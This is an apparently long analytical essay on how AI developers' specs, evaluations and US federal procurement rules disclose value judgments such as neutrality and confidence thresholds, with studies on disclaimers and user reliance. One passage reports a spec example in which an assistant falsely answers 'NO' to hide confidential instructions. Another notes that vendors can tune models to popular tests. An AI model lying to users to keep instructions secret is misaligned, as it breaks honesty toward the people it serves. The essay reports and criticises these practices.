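| Measured behavior | GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the Model Spec in 87% of test cases | The assistant sometimes breaks its own rules |

### Rules for contested questions

In the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to steer users, and counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. On factual questions, models should emphasize "positions with the strongest scientific support". On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should generally give context "without taking a stance", though they should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where no reasonable person disagrees, they should answer directly. OpenAI admits that this neutrality is controversial, because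 the assistant may stay neutral on things some people find morally offensive.

OpenAI's worked examples are often clearer than its rules. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI approves of an answer with a paragraph on the merits and drawbacks of each. It rejects one that calls adoption the better choice and lists ethical and environmental reasons, because the moralizing tone might alienate people with good reasons to use a breeder. The approved answer also has to put some point first, and opening with the point that adoption can save a life is still a framing choice, though a much milder one.

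OpenAI also wants models to give views attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support are different standards. If half the public worried about the chemical in the bottle but only one toxicologist in ten did, a 200-word answer would give the worry 100 words based on public acceptance and 20 based on expert opinion. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or how to combine it with the evidence, so someone who thinks the assistant plays down the danger can't use the rule to show that the assistant is wrong.

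The public has had some say in these rules. OpenAI ran a pilot in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. This is a small step toward Schroeder's democratic values, given that people use the assistant all over the world.

Objectivity is a default in OpenAI's Model Spec, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. For example, they can tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about this. It promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT, its own product, so the Model Spec is a better guide to ChatGPT than to other companies' assistants that run on the same model.

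The shop's assistant might not admit to the change either. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI ranked revealing confidential information as worse than lying. In one example, a confidential instruction bans the word "delve". When a user demands a yes-or-no answer about text from that instruction, the approved answer is a false "NO". OpenAI expects such cases to be very rare, and warns businesses that deceiving users may break its usage policies. Still, if a shop marked its safety limit as confidential, under this ranking the assistant should refuse to discuss the limit, or deny knowing about it if refusing would reveal it.

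### When to commit to an answer

Much of the reasoning in the same version's section on expressing uncertainty is about inductive risk. Under this section, models should express uncertainty whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". They should consider how unsure they are and what harm a mistake could do, from embarrassment to "serious physical harm". Before asking a clarifying question, they should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of being asked.

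OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, without giving any of them a numerical value: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking allows very different confidence thresholds. If a developer scores the five outcomes at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −5, a hedged answer has a higher expected score than no answer once the model is more than 50% sure. Dropping the hedge gains another 0.5 if the answer is right and loses another 4.5 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 4.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 90%. Under these scores, the model should decline to answer below 50%, hedge between 50% and 90%, and answer without a hedge above 90%.

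A second developer uses the same scores, except that a confident wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 5. Dropping the hedge now gains 0.5 points if the answer is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure, and hedging is never the best option. A model that is 60% sure the bottle is safe would hedge under the first set of scores and call it safe without hedging under the second, even though both developers could publish OpenAI's ranking word for word.

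OpenAI also tells models to express doubt in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This probably makes answers more pleasant to read, but it works against backtracking. For example, "I think the bottle is safe" could mean a 1% chance of harm or a 10% chance, and a parent who would accept at most 0.5% needs to know the figure. People can get it by asking, if they realize they need it.

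The guidance on uncertainty is also easier to override than the rule on objectivity. A user has to ask explicitly for a one-sided answer because, as OpenAI puts it, such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". But the section on uncertainty has the lowest level of authority, so hints in the conversation are enough to change what the model does. A user who writes in a hurry might therefore get fewer caveats without asking for fewer. A stronger rule on honesty still requires the model to clarify uncertainty "whenever needed", but the model has to judge when that is.

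### What a published threshold would look like

OpenAI could replace the ranking with a number. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proposed a scoring rule for tests that would also work as a public statement. Choose a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). As with the penalty that He and colleagues used in training, answering pays only when the model's chance of being right, *q*, is greater than *t*. The target and the penalty are therefore two ways of stating one value judgment, and a developer could publish both. Here is an invented schedule:

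| Question about | Loss from a wrong answer | Answer only if more than |
|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | 1 | 50% sure |
| A shop's opening hours | 3 | 75% sure |
| A product's safety | 49 | 98% sure |
| A dose of medicine | 99 | 99% sure |

Readers who have never thought in probabilities could still dispute the middle column. For example, a parent might think that a mistake about a baby bottle is much more than 49 times as bad as a right answer is good, and could write to tell the developer.

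The rule's weakness is that it assumes declining to answer does no harm. Someone who has swallowed the wrong pill and can't reach a doctor is worse off if the assistant declines. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the rule sets the threshold at 90%. But if declining loses 2 points, answering is better when *q* − 9(1 − *q*) is greater than −2, which is true above 70%. A developer would also have to publish the penalty for declining, which varies even more from user to user. Kalai and colleagues raised a similar concern when they called penalties based on real-world harm impractical.

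The confidence threshold is also of little use if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is at least 90%, but only 75% of those answers are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, it scores an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points per answer, and users would be better off if it didn't answer. So a developer should publish both the threshold and how often the model is right near it.

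### Thresholds inferred from guessing

Outsiders can try to infer a threshold from a model's behavior. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates for leading models that ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Turning these rates into thresholds requires an assumption about what the models know. The simplest is that a model's confidence is accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. If it answers only above *t*, it declines a share *t* of all questions and gets (1 − *t*)²/2 of them wrong. The guessing rate is the wrong answers divided by the wrong answers plus the refusals, which simplifies to

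(1 − *t*)² / (1 + *t*²)

A rate of 4% then implies a threshold of 75%, and a rate of 59% implies one of about 21%. Under the scoring rule, Gemini 4 Argon behaves as if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, and GPT-6.2 Astra behaves as if it loses about a quarter as many.

These figures are reliable only if the assumption holds, and it probably doesn't. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in its answers to 100 questions and 5% confidence in its answers to another 100. With any threshold between those two levels, it answers the first 100, gets 5 wrong and declines the rest, so its guessing rate is 5 out of 105, or about 5%. A low rate can therefore mean that a model is cautious, or just that its confidence clearly separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. A tester would need the model's confidence in each answer to tell which.

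Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% is large enough that it's worth asking which behavior the developers intended. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, so Astra's rate looks like a failure to follow the Model Spec. But the ranking is also compatible with valuing a right answer so highly that guessing is worthwhile even when a model is only 30% sure. A reader therefore can't tell from the ranking whether the guessing is intended. OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that two readers should agree on whether a typical answer breaks it, and the ranking seems to fail that standard here.

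### Changes outside the main documents

A model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Companies can change the prompt overnight without retraining the model. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for their chat apps. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The note describes the new tone but doesn't quote the prompt.

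Some entries in these notes record changes in value judgments without calling them that. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Whether a caveat is necessary depends on how bad a mistake would be. The update may well have been an improvement, but a reader of the note can't tell whether the model dropped empty disclaimers or useful warnings.

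The notes also cover how long models think before they answer, which is a choice between speed and accuracy much like the bottle assistant's choice of whether to search further. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time on two settings of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the time on a third setting, Extended, so for a few weeks people who had chosen that setting got less thinking than they had asked for. OpenAI restored the original time on February 4 and disclosed the mistake only after fixing it.

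OpenAI announced updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Critics can compare the dated versions to see what changed. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* worried that unless a company commits to keeping its public document complete, it could start using a secret one next year without breaking any promise. Comparing public versions wouldn't reveal this. The commenter also wanted the same openness about models that companies use only internally. OpenAI says that the public version may leave out details but is "fully consistent" with what it intends.

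### Whether the models follow the documents

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully follow the Model Spec. Part of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI usually tries to describe behavior up to three months ahead. Training can also teach a model something that contradicts the document, or to give right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had improved significantly since the previous May but still had a lot of room for growth.

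In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) split the Model Spec into 225 testable points and wrote 596 short conversations to test them. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. It scored each reply five times, and a reply counted as compliant if the median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the most recent model tested, in 87%.

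GPT-5.4 Thinking failed about 77 of the 596 tests. This doesn't mean that 13% of everyday answers break the rules, because the tests give equal weight to trivial and serious points and don't reflect how often each comes up. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Chance alone could move a score based on 596 cases by nearly 3 percentage points either way, so it may explain the small drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

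A bigger concern is that GPT-5 Thinking graded its own replies as well as the other models', and got the highest score. It may be the most compliant model, but it may also have missed faults in its own replies. To reduce this risk, the researchers had people label sample replies and checked that the grading notes led to the same verdicts.

The main obstacle to finding thresholds is that each point gets fewer than three tests on average. A tester has to ask about many products that differ only in risk to find the level at which an assistant stops calling them safe. Two or three conversations can show that a model hedges on a hard question and answers an easy one, but models with limits of 2% and 20% might both do that.

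Evidence from outside the company suggests less neutrality. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the liberal side approved of GPT's ordinary answers on divisive issues more than the conservative side did, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers told the model to give each side a short paragraph. The model could evidently write answers that both sides found acceptable, but didn't by default. This doesn't prove that the model broke a rule, because giving views attention according to the evidence could please one side more than the other.

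### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political bias. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants Claude to treat competing political viewpoints "with equal depth", and that the announcement came as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* adds that Anthropic tested two Claude models and several from competitors. The company also released the questions and grading instructions so that other companies could use and improve the test.

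The political pressure gave Anthropic a reason to publish evidence of neutrality when it did, but that doesn't make the results wrong. Releasing the materials is a good answer to suspicion about the results, because rivals and critics can rerun the test.

Anthropic used AI models as graders, then repeated the grading with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. If the graders agree, the result doesn't depend on one company's model. But both Democrats and Republicans in the Polarization Research Lab's study thought nearly all models favored Democratic views. If models share a slant, they could all rate a slanted answer as fair. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people from both sides, though people may approve of an answer because it flatters them.

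"Equal depth" is a different standard from OpenAI's "proportionately". If two politicians disagree about whether a chemical ban would save lives, and most of the evidence favors one of them, an answer following the equal-depth standard would give both the same space. An answer following OpenAI's standard would give more space to the one with better evidence. Each company could fairly call its own approach neutral and the other's biased. A neutrality score therefore depends on a value judgment about what neutrality is, and readers need to know that definition to use the score.

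### Whether readers trust the answers more

All of these tests compare a model's answers with a standard. They don't measure whether people who know about the documents trust the answers more, or whether that trust is better justified. They also don't resolve Abiri's concern that published rules might make a company's power seem more legitimate without limiting it much.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect. Those instructions were short and described what the chatbot was about to do to the reader. An 84-page constitution is long and general, so its effect on most users is likely to come through journalists and critics who read it for them.

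A useful experiment would show half of the participants a developer's rules on uncertainty, then give everyone a mix of sound and unsound answers. If the rules helped, the people who had read them would reject more of the unsound answers without rejecting more of the sound ones. The rules would probably need to include a number. Being told that an assistant mentions uncertainty when it matters gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another, but a cautious parent who reads that it calls products safe up to a 2% risk has a reason to ask for the estimated risk.

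## What US federal buyers require vendors to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves what to publish about their models' values, but a company that sells a language model to the US government has less choice. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It tells agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

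The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". So a model may argue for a carbon tax when a user asks it to. Apparently it may also favor one by default, as long as users can easily find out that it does. This is close to the philosophers' argument that openness makes the influence of values acceptable, but here a government contract can depend on that openness.

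### How far disclosure counts as compliance

The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Disclosure does not exempt vendors from the order's truth-seeking principle, so a developer that openly trained a model to deny a well-established finding would still violate the order.

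The ban on manipulating answers has no such exception either, and the order doesn't define "manipulate". If manipulation has to be hidden, a developer that discloses a slant isn't manipulating anyone. If any deliberate slant counts, the exception for disclosed judgments permits almost nothing. The first reading fits the rest of the order better, because there would be little point in letting vendors disclose judgments they may not make.

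The rule for developers also covers only what they do intentionally. If a bottle assistant's limit for "safe" drifted during training, nobody encoded the new limit intentionally. It's also unclear whether a 2% limit is "ideological". A manufacturer might call a strict limit environmentalist ideology, while a toxicologist might call it ordinary caution. The order doesn't define "ideological", and its examples of biased AI all concern race, sex or gender.

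### What agencies ask for

The budget office's director signed memorandum M-26-04, its instructions to agencies, on December 11, 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to determine whether its model complies. The vendor's documents are therefore evidence for the agency to assess, whereas in the order, disclosing a judgment is itself a way of complying.

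Every agency that seeks to buy a language model has to request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

A vendor could supply all four without revealing any value judgments. If a consumer agency bought the bottle assistant to answer questions from the public, the card might report how often the assistant gets chemistry questions right, but probably not how much risk a bottle can pose before the assistant stops calling it safe.

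Agencies can request more information if the planned use requires it, and Vought suggests they may need to when the public will use the model. This enhanced tier includes the system prompt, especially any instructions for cases where information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". Agencies can also ask which kinds of output the vendor's filters block, what it did in training to make answers factual, and whether it changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. They can request the methods and results of its bias evaluations. A reseller may have to disclose its own changes to another company's model.

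The request about system prompts comes closest to asking for an evidential threshold. If the prompt includes instructions to mention conflicting studies and recommend caution, the agency learns something useful about how the assistant frames its answers. But the prompt may not contain a numerical threshold, and it won't reveal one that the model learned in training.

The memo doesn't require vendors to disclose how they weighed missed harms against false alarms when setting a threshold. Suppose one developer uses the 2% limit and another uses 20% because it considers a missed harm only 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Both could hand over everything in the enhanced tier, and the agency still couldn't tell which limit it was buying. The memo also doesn't require vendors to disclose who chose the limit, or how often the model is right when its estimate is close to the limit.

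Bias evaluations wouldn't necessarily fill this gap. Vought's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask an assistant to argue for banning a chemical, then to argue against the ban, and compare the quality of the two arguments. An assistant could pass this test easily and still call a product safe when it carries a 20% risk of harm.

### Who sees the documents

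The vendor gives its documents to the agency, which is the buyer but often not the user. When a parent asks the consumer agency's assistant about a baby bottle, the parent is the "end user" under the order, and a system prompt in a procurement file isn't readily accessible to them. The memo doesn't require the agency to publish the prompt or the vendor to put it in the assistant's help pages, so a vendor could satisfy the agency's request and still leave users unaware of the judgments the order is meant to let them find.

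The agency could still check the documents as the parent's trust proxy, in Moore's sense, and refuse to pay if they fall short. But the parent's trust is better placed only if the agency checks well and the parent has reason to believe that it does. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, complains that the public can't see which agencies use which systems, on what terms, or what risks they identified. Without this information, whether people trust the assistant will depend on whether they trust the government, whatever the documents contain.

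An agency is also poorly placed to judge neutrality when its own government has taken a side. The order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as concepts that distort AI, which many Americans would dispute. Someone who disagrees with the administration might see its approval of a model as evidence that the model is slanted.

### The case for the rule

The government argues that it shouldn't spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order's first example is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Users hadn't asked for these changes and couldn't see which instruction had caused them, so a hidden value judgment affected a factual matter. Although the example is an image model, the two principles apply directly only to language models, and agencies need to follow the memo for image generators only "where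 practicable".

Setting conditions for its own purchases is also a fairly modest use of the government's power. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market and tells the budget office to leave vendors room for different approaches. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), notes that the memo bans no particular model and that many developers already publish some of the required information. But it also calls the memo the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to then, because the government, as the world's largest buyer, can influence how companies design their products.

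Disclosing something to a federal buyer can also have consequences that publishing it does not. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor won't correct a problem. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. Crowell & Moring adds that vendors could face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. A developer that publishes a limit of 2% but applies 5% may only embarrass itself, but it could lose money if it stated the 2% limit in a federal contract.

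### Vendors testing themselves

Hickok, whose organization campaigns for AI safeguards, calls the memo a good starting point but thinks it lets vendors evaluate their own models. An earlier budget office memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, which M-26-04 doesn't mention. Vendors can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and they choose how much detail to put in their system cards. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without one. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but said little about reducing it, and the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

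The memo asks for the results of evaluations a vendor has conducted, but doesn't require it to conduct any. This could discourage vendors from looking for problems, because a vendor that tests its model and finds a slant has a damaging result to disclose, which it could have avoided by not testing.

Hickok also objects that feedback about bad answers goes to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring it. That is only partly right, because agencies must also set up a process for their own staff to report violations. But that process is for "agency users", so a parent who gets a misleading answer about a bottle may be able to report it only to the vendor.

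The other main weakness is that agencies have to add the new terms to contracts signed before the memo only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Hickok notes that most of the big developers already had contracts. For example, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. If nobody amended that contract, it would run without the new terms until March 2027, a year after agencies had to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires in December 2027, so a renewed contract might be subject to it for only nine months.

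Hickok and other campaigners had warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. A White House official told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no repercussions and was expanding its use of Grok.

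### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their rules. The memo hasn't changed since, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists it as in force until December 11, 2027. But agencies have turned it into quite different contract terms.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, sets out one of the stricter versions of these requirements. Contractors must test for ideological bias with government-approved tests, provide summaries on request, and recheck their systems every year. They must describe their system prompts if the department asks, and give notice before making changes likely to affect neutrality or accuracy. They must also warn users directly about subjects on which the system is less reliable.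 The department is excluding contracts for operating its laboratories until it can work out how to apply the policy to research.

The letter repeats the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find, but only in its definitions. The clause that contractors sign allows a slant only if the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A vendor that admits its model leans left by default would therefore give the department evidence of a breach, which makes disclosing a slant riskier than it is under the order.

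By contrast, a June draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, would have made contractors ensure that developers built and monitored their models according to the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Many contractors resell or adapt other companies' models, and they objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors who said that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

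GSA then dropped most of the language about unbiased principles, including the ban on encoding ideological judgments. The new clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that give factual and objective answers, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful.

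| Text | What it forbids | What disclosure does |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Manipulating answers; intentionally encoding ideological judgments | Permits encoded judgments that users can readily find |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same | Helps the agency decide whether a model complies |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that favor or disfavor a party, ideology or viewpoint | Helps the department check, but doesn't excuse a slant |
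| GSA clause, October 2026 | No explicit ban on ideological judgments | Supplements the government's own tests |

The government's right to run its own tests partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, since a tester at GSA could measure an assistant's risk limit directly. But the financial penalty for failing could be tiny. The clause caps what a contractor owes for removing a model at 25% of the affected order, which would be about 10 cents at xAI's price of 42 cents, so losing the contract would matter far more.

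Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October 20 Pentagon memo called compliance with the White House rules mandatory and supplied contract templates. The office that needs a model selects the transparency requirements that suit its use and level of risk, so two offices could learn different things about the same model.

Critics welcomed GSA's retreat but still worry about the tests. The clause lets the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". Suppose the consumer agency's assistant calls a bottle safe and adds that some people would want a stricter limit. One official might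 consider the addition an honest acknowledgment of uncertainty, while another might consider it unsolicited environmentalist opinion. A cautious vendor could avoid the problem by training the assistant to leave it out.

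## How flags inside an answer change what readers rely on

The cautious vendor in that example removes a sentence saying that some people would want a stricter limit. What users lose depends on how they would have used that sentence. In each of the following three versions of the bottle answer, the assistant estimates a 1% chance of harm and calls a product safe if that chance is below 2%.

| Version | What the assistant writes |
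|---|---|
| Unflagged | "The bottle is safe for everyday use. It's also cheap, light and hard to break." |
| Generic disclaimer | The same, plus "I can make mistakes, so please check important information." |
| Specific flag | The same, plus "By 'safe' I mean less than a 2% chance of harm, and I estimate about 1% for this bottle. Some people would want a stricter limit. If yours is 0.5%, choose steel or glass." |

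The disclaimer would fit any answer, so it gives the cautious parent no more reason to hesitate than it gives the hiker. Readers learn from the flag which choice is contested and what would change if they chose differently. The flag is also more than twice as long as the answer it qualifies.

Readers who most need a flag may be the least likely to look for one. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which summaries that emphasized benefits significantly changed attitudes and intentions only among people who already had a fair amount of trust in AI.

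### Better reliance and less reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. This definition works for a sum or a diagnosis, but not for a value judgment such as "2% is safe enough", which is neither correct nor incorrect. For value judgments, the standard has to be the reader's own considered view, so relying on a framing is appropriate if the reader would endorse it on reflection.

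Suppose 100 people read the bottle answer. On reflection, 60 would endorse its framing and 40 would not. Without a flag, 80% of each group rely on the answer. Flag A lowers reliance to 60% in both groups. Flag B leaves the first group at 80% and lowers the second to 30%.

| | Unflagged | Flag A | Flag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely, and would endorse the framing | 48 | 36 | 48 |
| Rely, but would not endorse it | 32 | 24 | 12 |
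| All who rely | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Respond appropriately | 56 | 52 | 76 |

The last row adds the readers who rely on a framing they would endorse to those who ignore one they wouldn't. Compared with no flag, Flag B helps 20 more readers and Flag A leaves 4 more worse off, but an experiment that measured only average reliance would show the two flags to be equally effective.

Flag A fails because it puts off 12 readers who would endorse the framing and only 8 who would reject it. If 30 readers would endorse the framing and 70 would reject it, the same flag would raise the number who respond appropriately from 38 to 46. A flag that makes everyone warier therefore helps when most readers would reject the framing, but in that case the developer should probably change the framing instead.

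Comparing these counts directly assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. A parent might think it much worse to trust a bottle they would have rejected than to buy a steel one unnecessarily. If the first mistake is more than 1.5 times as bad as the second, even Flag A is better than no flag, though Flag B is still better than both.

### From noticing a flag to acting on it

A flag can change a decision only if the reader notices it, understands it, judges it relevant and acts on it. Of the 32 readers who would wrongly rely on the unflagged answer, Flag B stops 20, or 62.5%. If the four steps were equally hard, readers would have to complete each one about 89% of the time to produce that result.

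Real readers miss much more than that. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a chatbot's answer to a question about nanoparticles in sunscreen, much like the question about the bottle. Half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. When later asked whether they had read anything about the data sources, 55% of participants answered incorrectly. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, even among those who answered correctly.

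If only 45% of readers notice a flag, reliance among readers who wouldn't endorse the framing can only fall from 80% to 44%, even if every later step works perfectly.

Readers can also misunderstand a flag they notice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighted uncertain words in an AI's advice, using colors that reflected the probability the model had assigned to each word. That probability isn't the same as the likelihood that a claim is true. Every page explained that red meant "uncertain", but participants didn't learn what the uncertainty was about. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

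Flags about value judgments are particularly easy to dismiss as irrelevant. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), some people dismissed the sources they were given for AI answers on matters of opinion. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Someone who thinks bottle safety is purely a matter for toxicologists could dismiss a flag about values because they see the question as factual.

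The last step, acting on a flag, takes effort. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who trusted chatbots accepted answers unchecked even though they had fact-checking tools, and some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot. The specific flag on the bottle makes acting easier because a cautious reader learns from it what to buy instead. A reader who sees only "check important information" still has to work out what to check and where.

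### What disclaimers do

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) say in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers without much thought, even though all the major platforms warn that their models make mistakes. Todkar (2026) goes further, claiming in the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence", but the results don't support this.

Todkar had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice about money, medicine or AI, for a total of 378 ratings. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer, so the results don't show whether disclaimers changed it. The study also didn't measure whether people trusted the advice more than it deserved.

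Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The ratings were 3.40 for the bold disclaimer, 3.26 for the banner, and 3.12 among people who had seen no disclaimer. The differences weren't significant, and the last rating suggests that many people weren't really answering the question.

The experiment by Bo and colleagues is much more informative because it separates good advice from bad. They gave 400 Americans two hard reasoning questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the model GPT-4o, then answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

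| Advice came with | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% |
| A disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| The answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The highlighting worked much like Flag A, lowering reliance on correct and wrong advice by similar amounts. The disclaimer worked more like Flag B. If 100 people got correct advice and 100 got wrong advice, 110 of the 200 would respond appropriately with nothing added, 114 with highlighting and 127 with the disclaimer.

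In this disclaimer, which was a little more specific than most, the assistant asked readers to adapt the advice to their problem because "I may not have complete information about your context". That is good advice for a parent when the assistant knows nothing about the baby. But the evidence that the disclaimer improved reliance is weak. The improvement didn't carry over to the jars, and it was the only significant one among twelve comparisons in the study. Twelve independent tests of changes that have no effect would produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time.

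People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice.

### Explanations and shown reasoning

Łajewska and Balog tested explanations that disclosed an answer's faults. They had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of AI answers to the same question, one of which had been made worse on purpose, and say which they trusted more. The workers then judged each pair again with explanations that, for example, identified the passages supporting an answer or noted that it had "no traceable origin". Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

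That is a large improvement, but six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. In 135 cases, workers still didn't prefer the better answer after reading an accurate explanation of what was wrong with the other one. Their comments suggest that they often liked the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

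One type of explanation, which came close to a flag on framing, warned that an answer "focuses on just one aspect" and named a topic it had left out. This led workers to switch from the worse answer to the better one in 19 of 100 comparisons, compared with 27 for links between individual claims and their sources. Łajewska and Balog think readers could often see how much of a topic an answer covered without being told. That may be true of a question about the best Marvel movie, but a reader who has never heard of hormone disruption won't notice that the bottle answer leaves it out.

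Most explanations give reasons to believe the answer and leave out its faults. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they came with sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. A study described by UC Irvine (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

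Many assistants now show users the reasoning they wrote before answering. Even if that reasoning accurately reflects how the assistant reached its answer, it can lead readers to neglect what they know themselves. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that decided who was hired. The researchers told participants that the AI couldn't see this rating.

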